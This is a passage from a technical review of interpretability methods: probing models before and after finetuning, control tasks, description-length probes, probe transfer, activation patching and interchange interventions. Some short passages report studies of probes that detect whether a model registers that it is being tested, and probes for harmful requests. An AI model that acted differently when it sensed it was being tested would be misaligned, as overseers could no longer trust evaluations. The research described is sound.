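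S_P2 stayed at 89 or above in the finetuned model but dropped to about 80 in the four-shot model. Hou and colleagues conclude that finetuning makes the model follow the tree more clearly and reason more robustly when there are distractors. However, height at depth 1 coincides with sentence type, and also with position, because the *MechanisticProbe* code places all the facts before all the rules. The finetuned model may simply attend to facts and rules in more distinct ways.

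For ARC, the science questions, there are results only for the four-shot model. It correctly answered 56.32% of the questions with trees of depth 1 and 55.41% of those with depth 2. Its S_P1 selection scores were 97.49 and 96.49, the highest in the study, and its S_P2 scores were 61.73 and 53.40. This model got almost half of the answers wrong, while the finetuned model on ProofWriter got every answer right with an S_P1 of 17. S_P1 is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model can solve a problem, at least when comparing different tasks.

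The layer-by-layer analysis of four-shot LLaMA resembles that of GPT-2. On ProofWriter, S_P1 levelled off by the second layer, while S_P2 kept rising until the middle layers. The probe could identify statements at height 0 in the second layer and those at height 1 only later. Pan and colleagues conclude that in both models, lower layers select statements and higher layers carry out the reasoning steps. The probe scores do rise in that order, but they don't establish that the higher layers carry out reasoning, because attention to the input statements cannot show that the model reached a conclusion.

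### Removing attention heads

To test whether finetuned GPT-2 uses the information that the probe detects, the researchers removed some of its attention heads and measured the effect on accuracy. They first calculated each head's average attention in two ways, once by position in the list and once by rank. A head that consistently attends to the smallest number, for example, has low "size entropy" because its average attention is concentrated on one rank. A head that consistently attends to the fifth place in the list, whatever number is there, has low "position entropy". Most heads clearly belonged to one group or the other.

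Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy (about 14 of the 144), but changed little when they removed the 40% with the lowest position entropy. For k = 1, accuracy stayed high even after they removed 90% of the heads in order of position entropy, so a small fraction of the heads was enough to find the smallest number.

This test establishes that finetuned GPT-2 depends on heads that respond to rank, so these heads are not just a by-product. But a model that ranks numbers has to respond to their size whatever method it uses, so the test cannot distinguish the two-step tree from the alternatives. Hou and colleagues also claim that probe scores and accuracy are causally related, because removing the size-sensitive heads would lower both. However, they inferred the drop in probe scores from the definition of the tree and did not measure the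 scores again after removing heads. The experiment also does not separate early selection from late choice. That would require removing size-sensitive heads from the lower and upper layers in turn and checking for different kinds of mistakes.

### Probe scores, accuracy and robustness

The researchers also asked whether LLaMA does better on problems where the tree is easier to recover. They drew a random batch of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems, measured the four-shot model's accuracy and both probe scores on it, and repeated this 2,048 times. Across batches, accuracy correlated with S_P1 at 0.27 and with S_P2 at 0.71. The two probe scores were almost uncorrelated.

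A correlation of 0.71 means that S_P2 accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between batches. It is the study's strongest link between the tree and correct answers. But the model is the same for every batch, so some property of the problems could affect both measures. The number of distractors is an obvious candidate, because accuracy and S_P2 are both lower on the longer problems in the table. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since S_P1 depends even more on the number of distractors and should then have risen and fallen with S_P2. A correlation within the four-shot model also doesn't show whether finetuning improved accuracy by raising S_P2.

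For the robustness test, the researchers rewrote one useless statement in each problem in the form "That … is false", which should leave the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in batches where S_P2 was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where S_P2 was high. They conclude that a model's predictions are more reliable when its attention reflects the tree.

The *MechanisticProbe* code casts doubt on this result. To avoid altering a useful statement, the script checks whether the statement's text occurs in the proof. But the proof contains only statement labels, so the check never finds a match, and the script negates the first statement of every problem, whether or not the proof needs it. Negating a useful statement can change the correct answer, and the script would then mark a model wrong for giving the new correct answer. If the published figures came from this version, they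 mix a model's resistance to irrelevant changes with its response to relevant ones. The rise in accuracy after a supposedly harmful change also has no clear explanation.

### Does the before-and-after comparison hold?

The most serious problem with the GPT-2 comparison is that the pretrained model was given only the list, not the task. Each finetuned copy had learned from 980,000 examples which number to return, such as the fourth smallest. Nothing in the pretrained model's input indicated that task, so it is unsurprising that only the copy finetuned on it attended to the four smallest numbers.

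Pretrained GPT-2 can use the size of numbers when the text calls for it. *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-than?* tested the same small model on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where only a number above 32 makes sense. GPT-2 tends to predict such numbers, and the study identified a circuit of a few components that computes them. Comparing two years is much easier than ranking sixteen numbers, and pretrained GPT-2 might well fail at ranking even with a good prompt. But the low scores in the table don't establish that it would, since a prompt with several solved lists would at least have made the task clearer.

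Because each k has its own copy of GPT-2, each copy can have a fixed rank built into its weights, along with a good estimate of how large the answer usually is. A single model that received k in the prompt would have to use it to decide how many numbers to select. High scores across the eight copies therefore show that GPT-2 can learn eight different selections, but not that it learned one procedure with k as an input, which is what "algorithm" would normally suggest.

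The LLaMA comparison is better in this respect, because the original model did receive the task through its four solved examples, but it has other weaknesses. After unneeded layers were removed, the probe read the 17 lowest layers and two higher ones in the four-shot model, but only 14 layers, all from the lower half, in the finetuned one. The released code also processes the finetuned model's attention as it does the random network's, without solved examples and averaging over the question's tokens instead of taking the maximum. This processing alone could produce differences of 3 to 8 points in S_P1, which make up most of the gains at depth 1.

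The researchers did not compare the order of the layers before and after finetuning for either model. They ran the layer-by-layer probe only on finetuned GPT-2 and four-shot LLaMA. If anything, the LLaMA result suggests that the early selection and later ordering were present without finetuning. Because the trees have so few steps, the experiments also cannot show whether finetuning helps a model use the result of one hidden step in another. A shortcut would be most likely to skip this part of multi-step reasoning.

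Later work on ProofWriter partly answers one of these doubts. Zhong and colleagues tested how well a probe could predict a sentence's place in the proof without the rest of the problem. Their probes on Qwen3-14B had some success with the sentence alone and less with simple word features, but did much better with the full set of facts and rules. So a sentence's wording reveals something about its place, but a newer model's activations contain considerably more information. Zhong and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen3-4B as they wrote their answers. The graph recovered from the base model hardly improved during writing, while the graph recovered from the version trained for extended reasoning improved over a long stretch of text before accuracy rose. However, the base model answered early and wrote little, so this comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of the text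 in each model's context.

Several of the original conclusions hold. Pretrained and finetuned GPT-2 received identical lists, so the large difference in their attention must come from their weights. After finetuning, the last token attends to numbers according to their size, for small k clearly according to their rank, and singles out the answer in the top layers. This pattern appears whether the training changes the attention or the feedforward parameters, and the model needs the heads that produce it. The pattern fits the two-step tree, although other ways of ranking could produce much of it. The results do not support the claim that pretrained GPT-2 lacked the procedure, because it was never prompted to rank anything. For LLaMA, the evidence supports the modest claim that after finetuning, attention separated facts from rules more sharply in problems with many distractors, and the model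 solved all of these problems. The evidence does not establish whether it did so by following the annotated proof.

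## What must be controlled when probes compare a model before and after finetuning?

A probe score can rise after finetuning for several reasons. The model may now compute a value that it did not compute before, or it may have already represented the value in a form that a simple classifier could not easily read. The probe itself may compute the value from copies of the input that finetuning made easier to find. The finetuned model may also just be better adapted to the prompt format.

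Finetuning can add a new value to a model's activations or make an existing one easier to read, and the two are hard to tell apart. The prompt usually determines the correct label, and the activations come from the prompt, so strictly speaking finetuning cannot add information about the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. "New information" can therefore only mean that a simple probe with limited data now finds a value it could not find before. Because this depends on the probe, many of the standard controls test the probe rather than the model.

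### An early warning from BERT

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, which studied BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three older transformers that read a sentence in both directions at once. One of their linear probes had to tell intact sentences from sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. After the models were finetuned on judgments of grammatical acceptability, the probe's accuracy in the upper half of the layers rose by 4.7 percentage points in BERT, 5.4 in RoBERTa and 3.4 in ALBERT.

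Much of the probe's gain on word order probably came from finetuning moving existing information into the first token's vector, not from the models learning more about word order. The probe read only that vector, which finetuning trains to summarise the sentence. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead, the gains shrank to between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The first-token probe on the finetuned models also did not score much higher than a probe on the pretrained models' averaged vectors. In RoBERTa, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers after finetuning.

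Finetuning on film-review sentiment instead lowered the first-token probe's accuracy by 4.6 to 7.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the models had lost the information about word order or had only stopped storing it in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure what a probe can achieve by itself, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels every word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control version, the experimenter draws a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. If "cat" draws "adverb", every "cat" is an adverb. A control task thus has structure, because the word alone determines the output, and randomness, because each word's output is drawn independently of the others. No language model has learned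 these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The researchers probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and is not a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags, and it memorised the random ones so well that its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

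Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two sets of activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe exploits this. Finetuning could also change how easily a probe can read word identity, so a before-and-after study should report selectivity for both models.

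For the list problem, a control task would give each number in the pool a permanent random label, "in the tree" or "not in the tree". This would reveal a probe that memorises numbers, but not one that relies on their size, and size alone could explain much of finetuned GPT-2's S_P1. The experimenter therefore also needs to know how well the number alone predicts the real label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it seemed to be the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict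 to the false assumption that activations contain nothing that helps predict random tags. Activations contain the identity of each word, which determines its tag in the control task. Low selectivity is therefore a warning that the probe itself may account for some of a score, but it does not measure exactly how much.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to reach it. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations x, and the sender must transmit the labels y in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe that gave the correct label probability p, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

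In the online code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block. They retrain it on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue until all S blocks are through. The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | its activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

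where θᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels might be split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and, after retraining, 0.95 in the third, those blocks take about 61 and 37 bits, and the total is 198. If the probability in the second block is only 0.6, that block takes 295 bits and the total is 432, even though the final probe is just as good.

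A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. It treats them as uncertain, with a distribution β that the sender learns and a distribution α that both sides agreed on beforehand:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term measures how far the learned weights are from the agreed starting point, and so how complicated the probe is. The second is the expected length of the encoded labels.

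The two codes gave similar results on ELMo. At the word-embedding layer, which holds no information about context, a probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the variational code was longer for the random tags (267 kilobits against 163). If a probe is as accurate after finetuning as before but the code is shorter, the value has become easier to read. A shorter code doesn't show whether the pretrained model lacked the value or held it in a form that was harder to read.

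### Untrained networks, shuffled labels and held-out settings

An untrained network, the baseline in S_P1 and S_P2, shows how much a probe can recover from layers that mix their inputs without any training. When Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer.

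Such a baseline shows whether the pretrained model's score is meaningful, but it cannot explain a change between the two models. In S_P1, for example, Hou and colleagues subtract the same random-network score before and after finetuning, so it cancels out of the difference and affects only its scale.

In a shuffled-label test, the experimenter shuffles the real labels among the examples and retrains the probe. Unlike a control task, this leaves no rule to memorise, so accuracy on new problems should drop to chance. If it stays higher, the training and test sets probably overlap in some way. Shuffling within groups is a stricter test because it preserves any link between the group and the label. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed language models for whether a person or an AI had written a text, and shuffled the labels only among texts from the same original.

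Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted these controls to written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Their probe predicts whether an activation from a chain of thought would produce the right answer if inserted into a run without a chain of thought. Position in the text alone might predict this, so one control assigned a single random label to each position, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. They also kept all activations from the same question together in either the training or the test set, because activations from a single solution are strongly correlated.

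New questions of the same kind are a fairly easy test, so Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried their probes on other tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from the training task, 0.71 for other tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 for tasks with a different type. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes had learned something general, but a good part of their success depended on the task.

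### Training a new probe or transferring the old one

A before-and-after study can train a separate probe for each model to test whether each holds the value in a readable form. It can also train a probe on the pretrained model and apply it unchanged to the finetuned one to test whether that form has stayed the same.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four pretrained models, then applied them to two descendants of each, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one finetuned to follow instructions. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the descendants. The AUC of the transferred probes nevertheless changed by no more than 0.027 when tested on prompt types held out from the training prompt set.

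A linear probe computes a score w · x + b, and movement at right angles to w does not affect it. If each class formed a round cloud of the same size, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the classes after a rotation by an angle θ, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. Directions for labels unrelated to harm, such as whether the prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts in these models. A large angle is therefore poor evidence that finetuning changed a particular concept, or that an old probe will fail.

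Laubrock found less stability across six model families, and the amount depended on which tokens were probed. Laubrock measured d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. At the tokens of the text being judged, transferring a probe between the pretrained and finetuned models lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. New probes could still decode the authorship there, although in four families they did worse after finetuning on at least one set of texts. Finetuning had therefore rearranged the information at the answer position, and in some models also weakened it. The apparent stability at the text tokens is partly a ceiling effect, because many of those probes were already perfect. On short chat messages, where they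 were not, the largest loss was 0.16.

The two studies also defined a transferred probe differently. Tsatsos normalized the finetuned model's activations using the pretrained model's averages and scales. Laubrock normalized each model's activations using their own averages and spreads, so a uniform shift would not count as a failure. Reporting both versions would distinguish a shift from a change of direction.

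The table lists the main combinations, with "high" and "low" judged against the baselines above.

| New probe, pretrained model | New probe, finetuned model | Pretrained model's probe on finetuned model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | Finetuning made the value readable, by computing it or by changing its form |
| Medium | High | High | The value was present and became clearer in the same form |
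| High | High | High | The model kept the value in much the same form |
| High | High | Low | The model kept the value but rotated or shifted it |
| High | Low | Low | The model lost the value, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
| Low | Low | Low | This probe cannot read the value in either model |

For the first row, it also helps to test the finetuned model's probe on the pretrained model. If it works, the value was already present in the same form before finetuning, and the pretrained model's probe probably had too little data to find it. None of the rows shows that the model uses the value, because showing that requires a causal intervention.

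### The same task, text and position

These comparisons only make sense if both models have been told what to do, which the pretrained GPT-2 in the list experiments was not. A pretrained model has not been trained to follow instructions, so a few solved examples in the prompt are often the best way to convey the task. The finetuned model should then receive the same examples. It is also worth checking that each model attempts the task. Laubrock excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

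Chat models normally receive text wrapped in markers that show who is speaking. Laubrock compared the models on identical plain text and treated comparisons between plain text and chat format as confounded. However, plain text is unusual input for the chat model. Researchers can avoid choosing one format by running both models in both formats and comparing them only within each format.

The wording of an instruction can decide the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The study kept the task text fixed and varied the sentences around it in 36 combinations. When only the wording that signalled ordinary use changed, the correlation between probe score and model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5 ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance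 in the scores.

Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison with one wording at 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test problems would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, because different wordings rank the models differently. These probes were unusually likely to depend on wording, since Noël built them from the contrast between two wordings. A probe for an intermediate value should depend less on phrasing, but running several wordings on both models and reporting every result takes little extra work.

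Both probes should also read the same token, since results varied with token position in the studies by Mosbach and colleagues and by Laubrock. The "last token" may be a punctuation mark in one format and a chat marker in another. Picking each model's best layer on the test data favours the model with noisier scores, so Tsatsos chose layers using only the training prompts.

If each model writes out its own reasoning, the two are soon processing different text. This was the problem with Zhong and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B. The remedy is to run both models on the same written solution and report results on their own solutions separately.

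### When the label comes from the dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a perfect probe score can be misleading. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets, labelling the LogiQA 2.0 problems deductive, the ARC-Challenge problems inductive, and the αNLI problems, which involve choosing the best explanation, abductive. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the "reasoning mode" with 100% accuracy. Since each mode came from one dataset, the probe could equally have been identifying the dataset by its vocabulary or layout.

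The researchers then tried to remove the effect of format from the activations. They used a regression to predict each activation vector from the problem's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

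This conclusion goes too far, because the dataset determines the label exactly. For each dataset, the regression predicts roughly the average activation of its problems, and subtracting this prediction makes the three averages equal. A logistic regression probe can then do no better than ignore the activations, whatever they represented before. Suppose Qwen3-14B had a neuron with the value 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. After the subtraction, the neuron's value would be close to 0 for every problem, and the probe would fail even though the model represented the reasoning mode perfectly.

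Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the dataset may remove genuine signal, and leave it to future work to remove only the number of options and the response length. But response length is not purely a matter of format, since one kind of reasoning may take longer. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the mode with 33.3% accuracy. This is puzzling because only αNLI has two options, so a rule based on that number could get all of αNLI and half of the rest right, or 67%. They also tried to change the model's reasoning by altering its activations, but on at most 15 problems.

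The study is a strong argument against drawing each label from its own dataset, because a perfect probe score is then not evidence of separate reasoning modes. But the drop to chance is not evidence that the modes are absent, since it would have occurred whether or not they exist.

To separate a concept from its format, the data must include examples that pair the concept with a format it doesn't usually have. Devbunova (2026) built such a dataset in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, also to study whether models detect that they are being tested. It contains test questions and ordinary user requests, each in both a rigid benchmark format and a casual one. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark-format tests and casual requests, labelled 94.5% of the benchmark-format requests as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations mislabelled 7.2% of them.

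The second probe had evidently stopped relying on format, but it may not have learned the intended concept. All the ordinary requests came from one collection of user conversations and all the tests came from other sources, so the probe could still have relied on the topics typical of each. Ideally, problems with different labels come from the same generator and differ only in what determines the label.

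Where that is impossible, a classifier given only the words can measure how well they predict the label. Tsatsos used prompts in which alarming words also appear in harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On these prompts, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.73 and the probes on the pretrained models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93. On prompts from another source, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so for one of the four models the activations predicted the label barely better than the words did.

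### A worked design

Suppose the question is whether finetuning on the list problem makes a model represent which numbers are among the k smallest. The experiment could use lists of sixteen numbers between 1 and 99, with k between 2 and 8. The prompt states k and prints the list twice. At each token, a GPT-style model can use only that token and earlier ones, so it can't compare a number with the whole list until the second copy.

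Each list has one scored number, between 20 and 80, and the probe predicts whether it is among the k smallest. The lists come in pairs that differ in one number other than the scored one. In the short list 71, 12, 48, 90, 33 with k = 2, the scored number 33 is among the two smallest. Replacing 71 with 20 makes 33 the third smallest, so its label changes. A rule based only on k and the size of the scored number gets exactly one list right in each such pair. A text-only classifier that sees the whole list shows how much the probe could gain from a rough average. Both lists in a pair are in the same data split, and two values of k appear only in the test set.

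The experiment compares three models:

- the pretrained model
- a copy finetuned to return the k-th smallest number
- a copy finetuned on the same prompts to return the k-th number in the order of the list

The last copy learns the format equally well and also has to use k, but it never has to rank anything. Laubrock took a similar approach in a training study whose five finetuning conditions shared 20,000 conversations and differed only in a small set of added judgments. Researchers should repeat each kind of finetuning several times, because a model can learn different methods in different training runs, as Gatmiry and colleagues found with sorting.

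All three models receive the same plain text in several wordings, with and without four solved examples. The experimenter trains new linear probes for each model at every layer, using the last token of the scored number's second copy and, separately, the last token of the prompt. The experimenter also transfers probes between models in both directions. For each probe, the experimenter reports the accuracy, the online code length, the results with an untrained network and with labels shuffled within pairs, and the selectivity against a control task. The control task assigns a fixed random label to each combination of scored number and k.

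In a hypothetical comparison without solved examples, new probes reach 58% on the pretrained model, 93% on the ranking copy and 60% on the other copy, with similar selectivity throughout. This would mean that learning to rank, rather than familiarity with the prompt, made the label readable. If the other copy also reached 90%, familiarity with the format and with k would be the better explanation. If the pretrained model rose from 58% to 90% when solved examples were added to the prompt, their absence would explain its low score.

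## How can one tell whether the model uses what a probe decodes?

A probe can decode a value perfectly even when the model doesn't use that value to produce its answer. Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a + b + c. One neuron, S, holds a + b, while another, T, adds all three numbers directly from the input, and the output depends only on T. For 2 + 3 + 4, S is 5 and T is 9. A probe on this layer decodes a + b without error, which wrongly suggests that the network adds in two steps.

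Language models probably hold many such values, because pretraining prepares them to continue a text in many different ways. One example is the country, which the last token held in Merin's prompts about capital cities. To find out whether a model uses a value, an experimenter has to change that value and see what happens to the output.

### Erasing a property or disabling a component

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from a model's activations and measuring how much its behaviour changes. A common way to do this is iterative nullspace projection, which starts with an ordinary linear probe for the property. If the probe's weights form the vector w, the experimenter removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along w:

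h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

To test whether the model uses a property, the experimenter trains a linear probe to decode it, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations. Elazar and colleagues used this method to test, for example, whether BERT needs a word's part of speech to predict the word. They found no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much the task depended on it.

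Erasure can remove too much. In the adding network, the first round deletes S, and the answers stay the same. But T is correlated with a + b, since large totals tend to come from large numbers, so a new probe can still predict a + b better than guessing. The second round deletes T, and the network can no longer answer. Someone who saw only the final result would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on a + b. Measuring the effect after each round would reveal the problem here. In a large model, comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions also helps.

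A cruder test is to disable a whole component. The experimenter sets the output of a head or neuron to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much accuracy drops, much as Hou and colleagues did when they removed heads from GPT-2. A drop shows that the component matters on these inputs, but not which value it carries. If accuracy stays the same, another component may be doing the same job.

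### Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model computed on a different input. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, describe the procedure. The experimenter records a component's activations on a "clean" input with the answer r, inserts them into a run on a "corrupted" input with the answer r′, and measures

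LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)

A logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If the swap raises LD, the component carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses a specific algorithm by taking activations from one problem, the source, and swapping them in while the model solves another, the base. Ideally, rival hypotheses predict different answers for the chosen inputs. If the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 6 + 3 + 4, swapping in the first number, the sum of the first two or the total would change the answer to 13 in every case, so the result can't distinguish between them. With 6 + 5 + 1 as the source, the same swaps would give 13, 15 and 12, respectively.

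| What the swapped activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 9 |
| A copy of a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| A copy of b | 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 |
| The sum a + b | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| The sum b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The total | 12 |

Of these hypotheses, only a + b predicts 15, which is not the correct answer to either problem. One match could be luck, so researchers try many pairs of problems and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap.

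A complementary test, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that should have the same value. With 4 + 1 + 7 as the source, a + b is 5 in both problems, so the answer should stay at 9. If the activations held a copy of a, the answer would become 11. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a loss, a measure of prediction error, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. If the loss is 0.1 for the intact model and 0.4 after the swap, and L_random is 3.5, the score is 3.1 / 3.4, or 91%. Swapping an activation that the model ignores would also give a high score, so separate evidence is needed to show that the activation matters.

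### Searching for the right directions

A large model may spread a value over many neurons and use the same neurons for other values. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in a layer's vector space. It learns a rotation R of the space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

The mask m is 1 for coordinates that come from the source and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts only R, not the model's weights, to make the model's answers after swaps match those of the proposed algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

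Like any trained probe, the rotation needs testing on new examples. Researchers must also propose an algorithm before the search can start. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". A high IIA supports the proposed algorithm, but a different algorithm might match the network just as well.

### A transformer that climbs trees

Probes are easiest to judge in a model whose algorithm is fairly well known. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The model had six layers, one attention head per layer, and 1.2 million weights. Its input lists the edges of a tree, then a goal and the root, and it must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

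The model finds the path by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 1 → 2 → 5 → 9, where 1 is the root and 9 is the goal. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for the 9 in "5 → 9" now holds both nodes. It also copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. At that last position, the second layer attends to the edge that ends in 9 and copies its start, 5. The third layer does the same for the edge that ends in 5 and copies 2, and the fourth copies 1. The model then has the information it needs to choose 2 as its first step. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this "deduction heads". Each layer after the first can climb one edge, so a six-layer model can climb at most five.

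The probe results fit this account. A linear probe for the whole edge, applied at the position of the edge's end, scored an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the position of the edge's start, it reached only 0.19, as expected, because that position comes earlier and cannot receive information from the end. A probe for the goal, applied at the positions where the model writes the path, rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

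To test whether the model used these steps, the researchers applied causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. Swapping outputs according to these predicted roles preserved close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five edges. Swapping the outputs of a head that did nothing would also have preserved performance, but the last position gets information about the tree only through the six heads, so at least some of them must matter. On longer paths, the first four layers still fitted this account, but swaps in the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

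For these longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores pieces of the path at "register tokens", such as commas, whose content it no longer needs, and joins them later. A probe recovered the stored pieces with an F1 of 92.82%. Replacing the register tokens' activations had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five and a significant effect beyond that. If the model stores these pieces on every problem, a probe could decode them even on short paths, where they don't affect the result. A causal test on short paths alone would have missed their role in solving longer ones.

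The last two layers add a cruder rule, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children), so any other leaf is a dead end. A probe for the current node's children scored 0 after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The layer 6 result is weak evidence of an intermediate step, because the model's predictions come directly from that layer's output, and the probe may only be detecting which nodes the model is about to favour. The researchers also analysed the weights of the two heads and found that each edge lowers the score of the node at its end and raises the score of the node at its start, except for edges leading from the current node, which the heads skip. This lowers the scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree, keeps those of inner nodes roughly the same, and raises those of the current node's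 children that have children of their own.

This model thus combines an algorithm with a shortcut, and the path's length determines how much it needs the shortcut. The detailed analysis covers only edge lists that start from the leaves, although training used shuffled lists. The task also gives each node different tokens for the start and end of an edge, which makes the copying easier than it would be in English. Large language models may solve such problems differently.

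### Alpaca and the price range

Wu and colleagues applied interchange interventions to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow general instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- Left boundary: check whether the amount is above the lower price, then combine this with the upper price.
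- Both boundaries: make a separate yes-or-no check for each price, then combine the two results.
- Midpoint: compare the amount's distance from the middle of the range with half the range's width.
- Bracket identity: store the range as a single value, then check whether the amount falls inside it.

For example, a base problem might have the range 2.00 to 6.00 and the amount 1.00, and a source problem the range 3.00 to 8.00 and the amount 9.00. The answer to both is no. The source amount is above the source's lower price, so swapping in the result of that check should change the base answer to yes, because the base amount is already below its upper price. If the swapped coordinates held only the final answer, the model would still output no.

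The best IIA was 0.90 for the left boundary, 0.86 for both boundaries, 0.70 for the midpoint and 0.72 for bracket identity. Random rotations gave about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the other two. The boundary checks were complete around layer 10, a token or two after the amount, and their results later reached the final token. Each check took up 5% to 10% of the layer's dimensions.

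The results for the boundary checks are good, but they don't rule out that Alpaca also stores the range. Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the amount onward. The two prices come earlier in the prompt, so the model could store the range at those earlier positions and read it through attention.

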